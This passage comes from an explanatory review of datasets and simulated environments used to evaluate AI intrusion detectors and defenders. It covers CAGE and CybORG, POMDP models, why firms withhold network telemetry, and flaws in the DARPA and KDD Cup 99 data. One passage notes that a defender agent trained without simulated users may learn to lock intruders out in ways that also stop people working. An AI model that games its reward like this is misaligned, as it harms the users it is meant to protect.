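# Data and Simulated Environments for Evaluating AI in Cyber Security

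## What is being tested, and on what

Network intrusion detection and response means noticing that someone has broken into a computer network and limiting the damage. Traditionally, human experts write and maintain rules that set off an alarm when traffic fits a known bad pattern, and a person decides what to do about it. Researchers have applied machine learning to both detection and response, and the same techniques can also be used to carry out attacks. An operator needs evidence that such a system works before trusting it with a real network. That evidence comes from testing the system either on records from a network under attack or in a test network where it can act.

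### What a network records

Telemetry is the records that a network and its machines produce. The smallest unit is the packet, a short piece of transmitted data with addresses at the front, followed by the content, or payload. A flow summary condenses many packets into one line. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) defines a flow as a sequence of packets with common properties, usually the source and destination addresses, the port number at each end (which identifies the program the traffic is for) and the transport protocol. Host logs are each computer's own records of events such as logons and programs starting. Alerts come from an intrusion detector, a program that reads telemetry and flags suspected attacks.

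A company of any size collects all of these except, usually, the full packets, which take up too much storage space. The National Cyber and Information Security Agency's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, which agencies from several governments wrote together, suggests that a typical firm start with logs from the security software on laptops and servers, followed by those from network devices: connections that the firewall refused or let out, flow summaries from routers, and alerts from intrusion detectors. For US federal agencies, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires logs that show how an attacker got in and moved between machines. Agencies must keep these logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

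An invented example shows how the four kinds of record differ. An intruder already controls a workstation in a firm's accounts department. At 02:14 the intruder uses a stolen administrator password to log on from that workstation to a file server, and copies 48 megabytes of documents in 41 seconds.

| Record | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Packet (one of about 45,000) | 02:14:12.604, from 10.0.2.10 port 445 to 10.0.1.23 port 50112, TCP, 1,500 bytes, with a fragment of a document in the payload |
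| Flow summary | Start 02:14:07, duration 41 s, from 10.0.1.23 port 50112 to 10.0.2.10 port 445, TCP; 11,950 packets and 0.9 MB sent, 33,400 packets and 49.6 MB received |
| Host log on the file server | 02:14:08, event 4624 (successful logon), logon type 3 (over the network), account m.ortiz, source address 10.0.1.23 |
| Alert | 02:14:09, "Workstation reading administrative share", category "Potentially Bad Traffic", severity 2, same addresses and ports as the flow |

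Only the packets contain the documents, and encryption would make those unreadable. The flow summary has no payload, but encryption does not affect it and a firm can afford to store it.

The direction of a conversation in network flow data is less certain than the table suggests. Turcotte, Kent and Hash (2017) released about 90 days of records from the working network of Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Unified Host and Network Data Set*. They explain that most routers write a separate record for each direction of a conversation, with nothing to show which machine opened it. They had to pair the records and guess the opener from the port numbers, since a low port usually belongs to a server. This matters because an investigator tracking an intruder from machine to machine mainly wants to know which machine contacted which.

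The host log is the only one of the four that names the account. According to Microsoft's *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on*, Windows records a logon on the computer being accessed, so the intruder's move is recorded on the server, not the workstation. The source address may be missing, depending on how Windows checked the password. Alerts are easier to connect to other network records. *Eve JSON Format*, from the documentation for the widely used intrusion detector Suricata, shows one web session as an alert, a web record and a flow summary, all with the same identifying number.

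These records alone don't establish whether an attack took place. An administrator fetching files at night for a good reason would leave the same flow and logon records, and might well set off the same alert. Somebody who knows what happened has to add a label that marks a record as benign or part of an attack. A trace is a stored recording of traffic over some period. A public dataset for intrusion detection typically consists of one or more labeled traces, or labeled flow summaries drawn from them.

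### Detectors, defenders and attackers

A detector only sorts records into benign and suspicious. Some detectors match known attack patterns, while others learn what is normal on a network and flag departures from it. Testing a detector means comparing its classifications with the records' labels. Missed attacks and false alarms both matter. Goldschmidt and Chudá consider a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign records. If there is one attack record for every 100 benign ones, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

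A defender might isolate a machine, remove a malicious program or restore a server from a clean copy, and each of these actions can interrupt people's work. The standard public test for defenders is the second CAGE Challenge (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation), which simulates a medium-sized company network. *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as 13 machines in three sections (subnets), with 145 possible actions at every step: two that concern the whole network and eleven for each machine. The defender sees alerts and other telemetry but never the attacker's actual position.

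Some of the AI systems tested are attackers. In *CybORG*, Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker on a network with two target machines. It earned small rewards for learning about the network, moderate ones for gaining ordinary user access to a machine, and a large one for taking full control of the inner server. The shortest successful attack took seven steps in the right order, whereas a classifier of single records labels each one separately.

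Researchers name the sides by colour, as security exercises do. Red agents attack, blue agents defend, and green agents represent ordinary users. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that without green agents, a blue agent may learn to keep intruders out by methods that would also stop users from working. A side can have more than one agent. In the version of CAGE that *ACDZero* (2026) uses, several blue agents share the defence, and each observes only its own subnet.

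An attacker's foothold is its first point of access inside a network, and lateral movement is its spread from there to other machines. In the invented case, the workstation was the foothold and the logon to the file server was lateral movement. In CAGE 2, the red agent starts on a user's machine and takes a longer route. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, trace its path through the enterprise subnet to a target in the operational subnet. They count 11 machines, where Martinez and colleagues count 13. At each stage the agent discovers machines, scans one for weaknesses, breaks in and raises its privileges; on the target it then interrupts the services. The red agents in this test are fixed scripts. One heads straight for the operational server, and the other sweeps each subnet before moving inward. A red agent can also be a program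 that learns, or a large language model that chooses each action.

### Learning by trial and error

Many of the defenders, and some of the attackers, are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It is not told which action was right. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. One complete run of the test is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in an episode is the return. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes to raise the average return.

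Hicks and colleagues mention a typical set of rewards for a defender: −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring a machine, and +0.1 for taking no action. Suppose an intruder breaks into a single machine at step 4 of a ten-step episode, and the −2 applies at every step that ends with the machine compromised. A defender that never intervenes receives +0.1 ten times and −2 seven times, for a total of −13. One that restores the machine at step 5 scores −2.1. One that restores it at every step keeps the intruder out but scores −10, because it receives −1 each time. This ranking depends on the reward values the designer chose. If the penalty for a compromised machine is cut from 2 to 0.1, the defender that never intervenes scores highest, with +0.3 against −0.2 for the one that restores the machine at step 5.

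The formal version of this set-up is the Markov decision process, a model of a series of decisions in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action taken. Network defenders cannot see the full state, so researchers use the partially observable kind, usually shortened to POMDP. Hicks and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{P} = (S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma).$$

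Le and Stadler worked out what such a model contains for CAGE 2, partly by reading the CAGE 2 source code. The table below gives the meaning of each symbol, with their findings in the right-hand column.

| Symbol | General meaning | In the CAGE 2 network |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Set of states | For every machine: how far the attacker has got (seven levels, from "unknown to the attacker" to "services interrupted"), which services run on it, and which of them the attacker has scanned |
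| $A$ | Set of actions | Do nothing, or analyse, clean or restore one machine, or set up a decoy service on it |
| $P(s' \mid s,a)$ | Probability that state $s'$ follows from state $s$ and action $a$ | What the defender's action changes, and then what the attacker does next |
| $R$ | Rewards | Costs of actions, of compromised machines and of interrupted services |
| $\Omega$ | Set of observations | One of six readings per machine, such as "scanned", "alarm" or "no activity detected" |
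| $O(o \mid s,a)$ | Probability of observation $o$ | The intrusion detector's reliability: a break-in may or may not raise an alarm |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor, from 0 to 1 | How much later rewards count |

The reward at each step has a simple form. If $c_a$ is the cost of the action, $z(h)$ the subnet of machine $h$, and all the costs are negative numbers, then

$$r = c_a + \sum_{h}\Big(c_{z(h)}\,[h \text{ compromised}] + c_h\,[h \text{ interrupted}]\Big),$$

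where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\big]$, over an episode that ends at step $T$. Le and Stadler set $\gamma$ to 1, which gives the plain sum. Martinez and colleagues use 0.99, so that a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

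Since the state is hidden, the best a defender can do is to hold a belief $b_t(s)$, the probability of each state given everything it has observed and done so far. After each new observation it updates that belief:

$$b_t(s) \propto O(o_t \mid s, a_{t-1}) \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s').$$

The sum predicts where the attacker could be by now, and the factor in front weights each possibility by how well it fits the latest observation. Suppose a machine has a predicted 10% chance of being compromised, and the detector raises an alarm in 80% of steps on a compromised machine and 5% on a clean one. After an alarm, the chance is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. Whether that justifies restoring the machine depends on the costs in $R$. Nobody can compute the sum exactly for the whole network, which Le and Stadler estimate has around $10^{39}$ states, so their method tracks a sample of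 them.

The attacker has no symbol of its own. Its behaviour is part of $P$, as is the users' behaviour, because the blue agent's environment includes everything except the agent. Changing the attacker therefore changes $P$ and, strictly speaking, the problem. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a Markov decision process tends to describe one system, while network layouts and adversary behaviour vary.

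### Datasets and environments

A dataset is a fixed record of what happened on a network during some period, and nothing the tested system does changes it. This is useful for evaluating detectors, because two detectors can be tested on exactly the same records. Goldschmidt and Chudá consider unchanging datasets necessary for fair comparison, although they become less representative as they age.

A recording is much less useful to a defender. If the defender is given the recording of the invented intrusion and cuts the workstation off at 02:14:10, the recording carries on as before and the documents keep flowing. It doesn't show what the intruder would have tried next, or whether an accountant would have found the workstation offline in the morning. Standen and colleagues concluded that static datasets cannot teach this kind of behaviour, because the adversary's actions vary. A system that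 acts needs an environment, which changes in response to each action and returns a new observation. The environment may be a simulator, which computes the effects of actions from rules, or an emulator, which runs real software on a virtual network.

Datasets and simulated environments both depend on knowledge of real networks. A dataset has to be recorded on a real network or on a laboratory imitation, and building the imitation requires knowing what ordinary traffic looks like. Ordinary traffic differs between networks. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that the same attack, run with the same settings on two networks, will probably produce different traffic, and Turcotte and colleagues found that the format and content of host logs vary drastically between organisations. Records can also mislead people who don't know the network they came from. In 57% of the joined TCP flows from Los Alamos, traffic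 in one direction was missing, largely because the laboratory had set its sensors to export only one direction on many routes. An outsider could easily mistake these flows for unanswered connections.

The builder of an environment must also know which machines communicate with each other, what software they run, what the monitoring tools report and with what delay, and how long a restoration takes. Hicks and colleagues recommend basing green agents on real logs or statistical models of network activity. Setting the penalties in $R$ requires judging which servers' loss would harm the business most. Staff at the firms that run the networks know these things, but the firms seldom publish them, mainly out of concern for security and privacy.

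## Why firms keep network and attack data to themselves

Firms keep network records to themselves because of security, privacy, contracts, legal exposure, commercial advantage and cost. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI. Much of the evidence about firms' motives is testimony from researchers and security companies that work with such data.

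### Exposing the network

The security argument for withholding network records is that publishing them makes a successful attack more likely. The records reveal a network's layout and weak points, and an attacker who already knows the layout needs less time inside the network and makes fewer detectable mistakes.

The invented intrusion in the accounts department illustrates the first premise. Its flow summary shows that an ordinary workstation can reach the file server on port 445, and its logon record identifies an account with administrator rights. A month of such records would also show when backups run and which machines accept connections from which others. The alerts would show what the intrusion detector flags and, by their absence, what it misses.

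At an online workshop in July 2021, William Hewlett, director of AI research at the security company Palo Alto Networks, said that customers guard their data partly for privacy and partly because any public information about their network operations might help adversaries (Davidson, Wang and Welch, *NSF Workshop Report*). Hewlett was describing his company's customers, and vendors have their own reasons for keeping the data, but other participants shared the concern about helping adversaries. Anita Nikolich of the University of Illinois warned that academic studies often rely on unrealistic models and so understate the potential for harm. Participants also discussed an internet-mapping project that helped researchers understand the internet's resilience but may have given attackers a large-scale map.

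It is uncertain how much attackers would learn from a recording that they could not find out anyway. An intruder with a foothold can scan the network, as the red agents in CAGE 2 do, and nobody can reach an internal address such as 10.0.2.10 directly from the internet. Layouts also change, so a trace released two years late is partly out of date. Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, published its records after replacing the names of users and machines with codes. These points apply more strongly to old, processed records than to recent, raw ones. An intruder who already has a map of the network can skip scanning, which risks detection. Attackers can also sometimes reverse the anonymisation.

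This caution affects which networks researchers can study. Tejas Patel of DARPA, the US military's research agency, told the workshop that university data is attractive because Defense Department network data is heavily restricted. Other participants questioned whether university networks are representative.

### Personal data and customers' secrets

Packets can contain whatever people send, including medical letters, salaries and a customer's designs. Even a flow summary can reveal private information if it shows a connection from one employee's laptop to a clinic or a dating site. Participants in the Virginia workshop worried that campus records might identify LGBTQIA people, and asked for careful thought about harm to threatened groups.

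In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs such records. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which can include an internet address. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that even an address that changes between connections is personal data for a website operator with legal means of finding out who used it. A firm needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Article 6(1)(f) allows uses that serve a legitimate interest, unless the interests of the people concerned override it. Recital 49, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, recognises network security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate" for that purpose.

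A firm can therefore usually justify monitoring its own network, but publishing a trace is a separate use that needs its own justification. The rules are more lenient for scientific research, for which a firm may reuse data it collected for another purpose if it applies safeguards, such as keeping the data to a minimum and replacing names with codes. Giving vetted researchers access under controlled conditions fits these rules much better than offering a public download. For the most serious infringements, regulators can fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

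Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. In 2025 the Court of Justice accepted that coded records may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone, although they remain personal data for the firm that holds the key. But it is hard to make records anonymous without ruining them. Mirkovic, Hayne and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Datasets*, find that privacy and usefulness often conflict, with no good technical way to satisfy both. For example, researchers can match addresses across two datasets only if both providers left the addresses unchanged or disguised them in the same way.

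A network trace can contain customers' business secrets that no data broker sells. It can also contain personal data, which some panelists at the workshop pointed out is already easy to buy, with as many as 10,000 attributes on a single person. The extra harm from sharing that personal data might therefore seem small, but a firm still has its own duties.

### Contracts

A firm may have promised its customers, suppliers or service providers to keep their information confidential. To release a trace, it must then find out whose information the trace contains and ask each party for permission. Davidson and colleagues report a similar problem at universities, which may not own all the data that crosses their networks.

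Institutions usually negotiate data-sharing terms in pairs, and renegotiating is slow. The workshop's participants thought legal questions might be a bigger barrier to collaboration than buying and running computers to store the data. Lawyers at different institutions also disagree about what the law allows.

All of this evidence comes from universities, but a security vendor with thousands of customers would face the same problem on a larger scale. Contracts are easier to change than laws, and under the ACCORD framework the state negotiates data sharing, risk management and legal compliance once on behalf of all Virginia's universities. A vendor could similarly put a research clause in its standard terms, if its customers would accept one.

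### Lawsuits, regulators and reputation

A recording of an attack also shows how well the firm defended itself. It may show a server that the firm had left unpatched for months, or an alert that nobody answered. Customers whose data the attacker stole could use the recording to argue that the firm was negligent, and regulators could use it as evidence. Even if neither group does so, competitors and journalists can read it.

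US lawmakers wrote protections into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to address this fear, but the fear persists. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that experts told GAO that uncertainty about liability is a key reason firms are reluctant to share information voluntarily about AI tools.

Many attacks become public whatever the firm does. The GDPR obliges firms to report many breaches of personal data, and a 2022 US law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents and ransom payments to the government. The rule implementing the US law missed its October 2025 deadline and has been under White House review since 1 October 2026. Once an attack is public, releasing a trace of it can do less further damage to the firm's reputation. The trace can still do legal damage, because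 it lets the other side's expert reconstruct the incident hour by hour, in far more detail than the few pages of a notice to a regulator.

Nobody has good figures for the size of this risk. In 2019 researchers from the University of Cambridge collected the best available data on the costs of breaches, and Dark Reading's *Better Cybersecurity Research Requires More Data Sharing* described the result as very scattershot. Lawyers advising a firm on whether to share its data can't estimate the possible loss, and most of the benefit would go to others.

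### Telemetry as a commercial asset

Hewlett told the Virginia workshop that "having more data makes your classifier more accurate." A company that sells intrusion detection to thousands of customers sees attacks that no single customer sees. A rival could train a similar detector on the same records, so a vendor that publishes them gives up some of its competitive advantage.

The universities at the workshop also saw commercial value in pooled records. Some participants suggested selling threat intelligence drawn from the pool by subscription to organisations that contribute no data. They also recalled NSFNET, the publicly funded network that served as an early backbone of the internet. After the government handed it to commercial operators, prices fell, but "all data disappeared" for researchers.

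This evidence is indirect, since it shows that vendors have a motive but not that any of them refused a request because of it. Competing firms do share some information, such as the threat intelligence that companies exchange as members of the Cyber Threat Alliance. Those members get something back from each other, whereas a firm that publishes its telemetry gets nothing from most of the people who download it. A vendor could publish its records once they are too old to help a rival, but by then they would also be less useful for testing detectors against current attacks.

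### Work that nobody pays for

Firms already collect telemetry for their own use, so collection adds little to the cost of a release. But someone still has to remove the sensitive parts, label the attacks, and document the network well enough for outsiders to interpret the records. Mirkovic and colleagues complain that data providers are "rarely compensated" and so have few resources for this work. They blame the lack of payment for the many available datasets that are opportunistic and poorly labeled.

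Labelling is hard because often nobody knows for certain what happened. Data providers frequently label records with a commercial security tool, but such tools miss attacks, mistake harmless events for attacks and may not raise an alert until some time after an attack begins. A detector trained on those labels learns the tool's mistakes. After a serious intrusion, a firm may already have paid investigators to work out which records belong to the attacker, which gives it some accurate labels at no extra cost. But the investigators have no reason to check the millions of other records, which could include traces of a second intruder.

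The Virginia panelists observed that research funders will pay for equipment but that money for staff is harder to find and sustain. Grants typically last three or four years, but datasets need maintenance for much longer.

Academic researchers have fewer commercial secrets than firms, but most of those who create datasets don't share them either. Dark Reading reported on a University of Tulsa sample of 965 cybersecurity papers. The percentages it gave imply that about 300 papers created a dataset and about 58 of those made it public. Papers with public datasets gained about four extra citations a year, but that was apparently not enough to persuade most researchers to share. Some may have obtained their data under agreements that forbid release, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the work involved in sharing. Sam Ransbotham of Boston College, who co-chaired the conference where the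 Tulsa group presented its work, said that researchers all want such datasets, but nobody wants the job of producing and publishing them.

### What US law protects

The 2015 Act allows private firms to share two kinds of information with each other and with the government: cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. According to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" such things as malicious scanning, a vulnerability, a way past a security control, or the channel through which an attacker controls infected machines. Defensive measures include firewall rules and detection signatures.

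The Act covers a firm only when it shares information to protect computer systems or the data on them. Before sharing an indicator, the firm must remove anything that it knows identifies a particular person and is not directly related to the threat. If the firm meets these and a few other conditions, courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over the sharing, and antitrust law does not apply. The Act also overrides conflicting federal and state laws, including privacy laws. When a firm shares information with the government, that information is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, regulators cannot use it in an enforcement action against the firm, and the firm keeps any trade secret rights. To be protected from lawsuits when sharing with the federal government, a firm must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's system or communicate with its own regulator.

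These protections probably don't cover the release of a full trace. The two departments give the example of a hacked computer's hard drive. Indicators extracted from the drive would qualify, but sharing its entire contents may fall outside the Act because most of the contents describe no threat. The departments apply the same limit to bulk sharing of network logs and flow records. A firm may add context that others need to recognise a threat, such as examples of a user's normal logons next to the abnormal ones, but it would be hard to justify including several weeks of everyone's ordinary traffic on that ground. Sharing outside the Act is not automatically illegal, but the firm has to rely on whatever other laws apply. The Act also does not protect sharing with foreign powers, and they can download any trace that a firm publishes openly.

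The Act now depends on short-term extensions. Congress originally passed it for ten years, and it has since lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. A stopgap funding law then moved its expiry to 11 December 2026. On 8 December, Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that a new House spending bill would extend it once more. A longer renewal has stalled in the Senate. Starks (2026) explained in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups want the annual defence bill to include the ten-year extension that the House has passed. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long extension only if it includes provisions meant to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

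The lapses were a rough test of how much legal protection matters. The Congressional Research Service warned in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) that without the Act, firms might be less willing to share with the government and with each other. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, though the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. The Alliance's members already had routines for sharing, and their experience suggests that established exchanges can survive short gaps in protection. It is weak evidence about firms that have never shared, and even weaker evidence about the release of telemetry, which the Act hardly protected.

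### Threat indicators and full telemetry

Suppose the intruder in the invented case controlled the workstation through a malicious program that contacted a server on the internet. The firm could share the server's address and the program's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Other firms could then block the address and search their own machines for the file. Neither of these indicators reveals anything about the victim's network. The US government's automated exchange also withholds the submitting firm's name from other participants unless the firm agrees to its release. Even so, the Congressional Research Service notes that the exchange mainly distributes indicators from government agencies.

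Indicators help firms stop an attack that another firm has already seen, but they are of little use for testing an intrusion detector because they include no ordinary traffic. Mirkovic and colleagues stress that researchers need enough of both attacks and "peace-time" events. If the firm released 100,000 flow summaries, 40 of which belonged to the intruder, a tester could count how many of the 40 a detector caught and how many of the other 99,960 it wrongly flagged. With only an address and a hash, the tester can't measure false alarms, because there is no ordinary traffic to flag.

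Indicators also go out of date quickly, because the attacker can rent another server and even a trivial change to the program gives it a different hash. The pattern in the telemetry, a logon at night from an unusual machine followed by a large copy, is harder to change and may recur in other people's attacks. Builders of simulated environments also need this kind of detail. A firm can therefore exchange indicators every day without contributing anything researchers could use to build a dataset or simulator.

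### Private cost and public benefit

A firm might withhold data even when the total benefit of releasing it would exceed the total cost. In an invented example, preparing a trace costs the firm $200,000. Releasing it also carries a 1% chance of a $20 million loss from an attack or a lawsuit, which is an expected cost of another $200,000. The firm gains $50,000 from the release, perhaps because researchers find a weakness in its defences. The trace is worth $10,000 to each of 100 research groups.

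| | Firm | Research groups | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | −$200,000 | 0 | −$200,000 |
| Expected loss | −$200,000 | 0 | −$200,000 |
| Benefit | +$50,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,050,000 |
| Total | −$350,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$650,000 |

In general, let $c$ be the cost of preparation, $p$ the probability of a loss of size $L$, $b$ the firm's own benefit, and $v$ the value to each of $n$ research groups. The firm gains from release only if

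$$b > c + pL,$$

whereas the firm and the research groups together gain if

$$b + nv > c + pL.$$

Releasing the data benefits society but harms the firm when the costs are greater than the firm's own benefit, $b$, but less than the total benefit to society, $b + nv$. Here the costs are $400,000, the firm's benefit is $50,000, and the total benefit is $1,050,000.

Any payment to the firm between $350,000 and $1 million would leave both sides better off. At the lower end, each research group would contribute $3,500 for data worth $10,000 to it. But once the trace is public, a group can download it without paying, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The firm could limit access to subscribers, but this would exclude anyone who can't afford the fee. A government or foundation could also pay for the release and leave the data open to all.

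Better technical protection alone would not change the firm's decision in this example. Even if it removed the risk and cost nothing, the firm would still lose $150,000, because preparing the data costs $200,000 and brings in only $50,000.

The conclusion that society benefits depends on counting everyone's gains and losses. If the accident, which has a 1% chance of happening, would also cost the firm's customers $65 million, their expected loss would be $650,000, which cancels the whole gain. The firm's loss may also overstate the loss to society, since customers who leave spend their money at a competitor instead. A $20 million loss could also bankrupt a small company, which might reasonably demand far more than $200,000 to accept the risk.

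### Technical protection, payment, law and obligation

The reasons for withholding data differ in how much better technical protection would help:

| Reason | What better protection could do | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing the network | Remove most of the risk, if outsiders could not recover the layout | Little, once firms trusted the method |
| Personal data and customers' secrets | Take the records outside privacy law, if they became truly anonymous | Clear legal rules for records that stay useful but identifiable |
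| Contracts | Make customers readier to agree | New terms, or one agreement that covers many institutions |
| Lawsuits, regulators and reputation | Hide which firm the data came from, though a well-known attack may give it away | Legal protection that extends to telemetry |
| Commercial advantage | Very little, since data that is useful to researchers is useful to rivals | Payment or obligation |
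| Cleaning and labelling | Automate some of the work, while adding costs of its own | Payment |

Requiring firms to share data is the least developed of these remedies. The Congressional Research Service mentions that Congress could require security firms, cloud providers or critical infrastructure operators to share threat information under the 2015 Act. Unless Congress also widened the Act's definitions, this requirement would yield more indicators but no labeled traces.

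Mirkovic and colleagues don't expect a technical solution to the privacy problem soon. They recommend that data providers vet researchers, sign agreements with them and widen their access gradually. Providers should also be able to trace a leak to the person responsible and withdraw that person's access.

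## The public datasets in use and their faults

Researchers who can't get records from firms mostly test intrusion detectors on public datasets made in laboratories, or on data they collect themselves. Goldschmidt and Chudá reviewed 89 public datasets in 2025, building on *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets* (2019). They downloaded each one and examined the data directly, because the documentation was sometimes wrong, and they recorded 13 properties:

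| Category | Properties |
|---|---|
| General information | Year of collection; purpose; source of the normal traffic; source, number and types of attacks |
| Nature of the data | Format; number of features (measured quantities, such as a flow's duration); which parts are anonymised |
| Volume | Number of records; length of the recording |
| Network | Type and size; whether the recording covers all of it |
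| Evaluation | Whether training and test data come ready separated; whether the records have labels |

Only 17% of the datasets have entirely real normal traffic, meaning traffic from people using a network for their own purposes. Another 71% have only emulated normal traffic, which scripts, traffic generators or hired people produce on a test network, and 8% combine the two. Real attacks appear in 19% of the datasets. The test networks are usually small, and 60% have fewer than 100 machines.

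Datasets are no longer scarce, as 51 of the 89 have appeared since 2020. Goldschmidt and Chudá think the bigger problem may be that researchers don't know which datasets exist or how to use them properly. They looked at 45 papers on intrusion detection from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023. Most used data that the researchers had collected for the purpose and mostly didn't release, so nobody else could repeat the test. The most popular public dataset, CICIDS2017, appeared in 29% of the papers. Two much older ones, NSL-KDD and KDD Cup 99, appeared three times and once, respectively, but are still the most popular in surveys that cover less selective publications and longer periods.

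### The DARPA evaluations and KDD Cup 99

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the first large comparative tests of intrusion detectors, with DARPA funding. To avoid exposing anyone's private data, its staff wrote software that imitated the users of an Air Force base. They launched attacks on the imitation base and recorded the packets. In the 1999 test, eight organisations entered 18 detectors. The best four caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect when limited to ten false alarms a day.

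McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, questioned whether such scores predicted how detectors would perform on real networks. The laboratory scored a detector by the attacks it caught and the false alarms it raised. False alarms come only from the background traffic, so he argued that the false-alarm score is informative only if detectors react to the artificial background as they would to a real one. The laboratory had published no evidence that they do. Real internet traffic contains many malformed and odd-looking packets that are harmless but might set off an alarm, and McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included them.

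He also found the traffic surprisingly light. On four days that he checked in the 1998 training data, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, although the simulated base supposedly had hundreds of workstations. One building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged 500 kilobits per second. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a detector that raised ten a day on the simulated base would raise about 100 or more in that building.

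The attacks were unrealistic too. The laboratory used similar numbers of each broad type, although in practice scans and probes were by far the most common. Nearly all the attacks in the 1998 test phase targeted a handful of machines, and 45 of about 100 hit the same one. A single computer simulated most of the other machines on the base. A developer who noticed this could have cut false alarms by ignoring most of the network, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

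McHugh showed that the scores lacked support, but not that they were wrong. He asked whether the artificial conditions mattered and answered, "Perhaps and perhaps not." He also credited the evaluation with being the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison.

Three years later, Mahoney and Chan (2003) showed in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* that the artificial conditions did matter. They built a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work." It read one byte of the packet that opens each connection. During training it recorded which of the 256 possible values occurred, and afterwards it raised an alarm whenever a new value appeared, at most once a minute. They trained it on the third week of the 1999 data, which contains no attacks according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, and tested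 it on the final two weeks.

The best version of the detector used the third byte of the sender's internet address. It caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms over the whole test. That would have put it among the top entries in 1999. Mahoney and Chan then added an equal duration of real traffic from a university department's server to both the training and test data. With the added traffic, the detector caught no attacks and raised no false alarms.

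The reason is that the imitation internet contained so few machines. In the two attack-free weeks, only 29 outside addresses opened connections to the base, so almost any address that turned up later was suspicious. Unfamiliar addresses are normal on a public web server. The university server received connections from 24,924 addresses, and 45% of them appeared only once.

A second clue came from the time-to-live field, a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually expire. A KDnuggets (2007) article arguing that researchers should abandon the data reported that all the malicious packets had a value of 126 or 253, while almost all the benign ones had 127 or 254. The laboratory had generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines. A detector that used only this field caught 24 attacks with 4 false alarms on the original data, and 5 attacks with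 43 false alarms on the mixed data.

Mahoney and Chan recorded the real traffic from one server about three years after the simulation, so it doesn't represent networks in general. But it is enough to show that a detector could score highly on the DARPA data without being able to recognise attacks. The same problem affected more serious detectors. Mahoney and Chan tested five, four of which they had developed themselves. These also caught fewer attacks on the mixed traffic, though they caught them for more plausible reasons.

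KDD Cup 99, a dataset made for a machine learning competition, brought the 1998 data to many more researchers. Its creators converted the recordings into about five million labeled records with 41 features each. Researchers no longer needed to process packets, and the dataset became the standard benchmark for years. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009), in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, found two faults that led to very poor evaluations of detectors, and they selected a smaller set of records, NSL-KDD, to avoid these faults. A well-known fault of KDD Cup 99 is its repeated records, which make up 78% of the training data and 75% of the test data according to *Hybrid Model For Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020).

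Repeated records inflate a detector's score when it handles the common ones well. Suppose a test has 1,000 records: 751 copies of one record from a flood of traffic, and 249 that are all different. A detector that recognises the flood and gets half of the rest right scores about 88%. If each distinct record counts once, it scores about 50%. NSL-KDD fixes the repetition, but its records still come from the same 1998 simulation of an Air Force base.

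### CICIDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made CICIDS2017 to provide more modern traffic and attacks. According to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), the institute simulated the activity of 25 users in a controlled environment for five days. It launched 14 kinds of attack, such as password guessing, floods of traffic and Heartbleed, which exploits a bug that leaks a server's memory. A program called CICFlowMeter turned the packets into flow summaries with about 80 features each.

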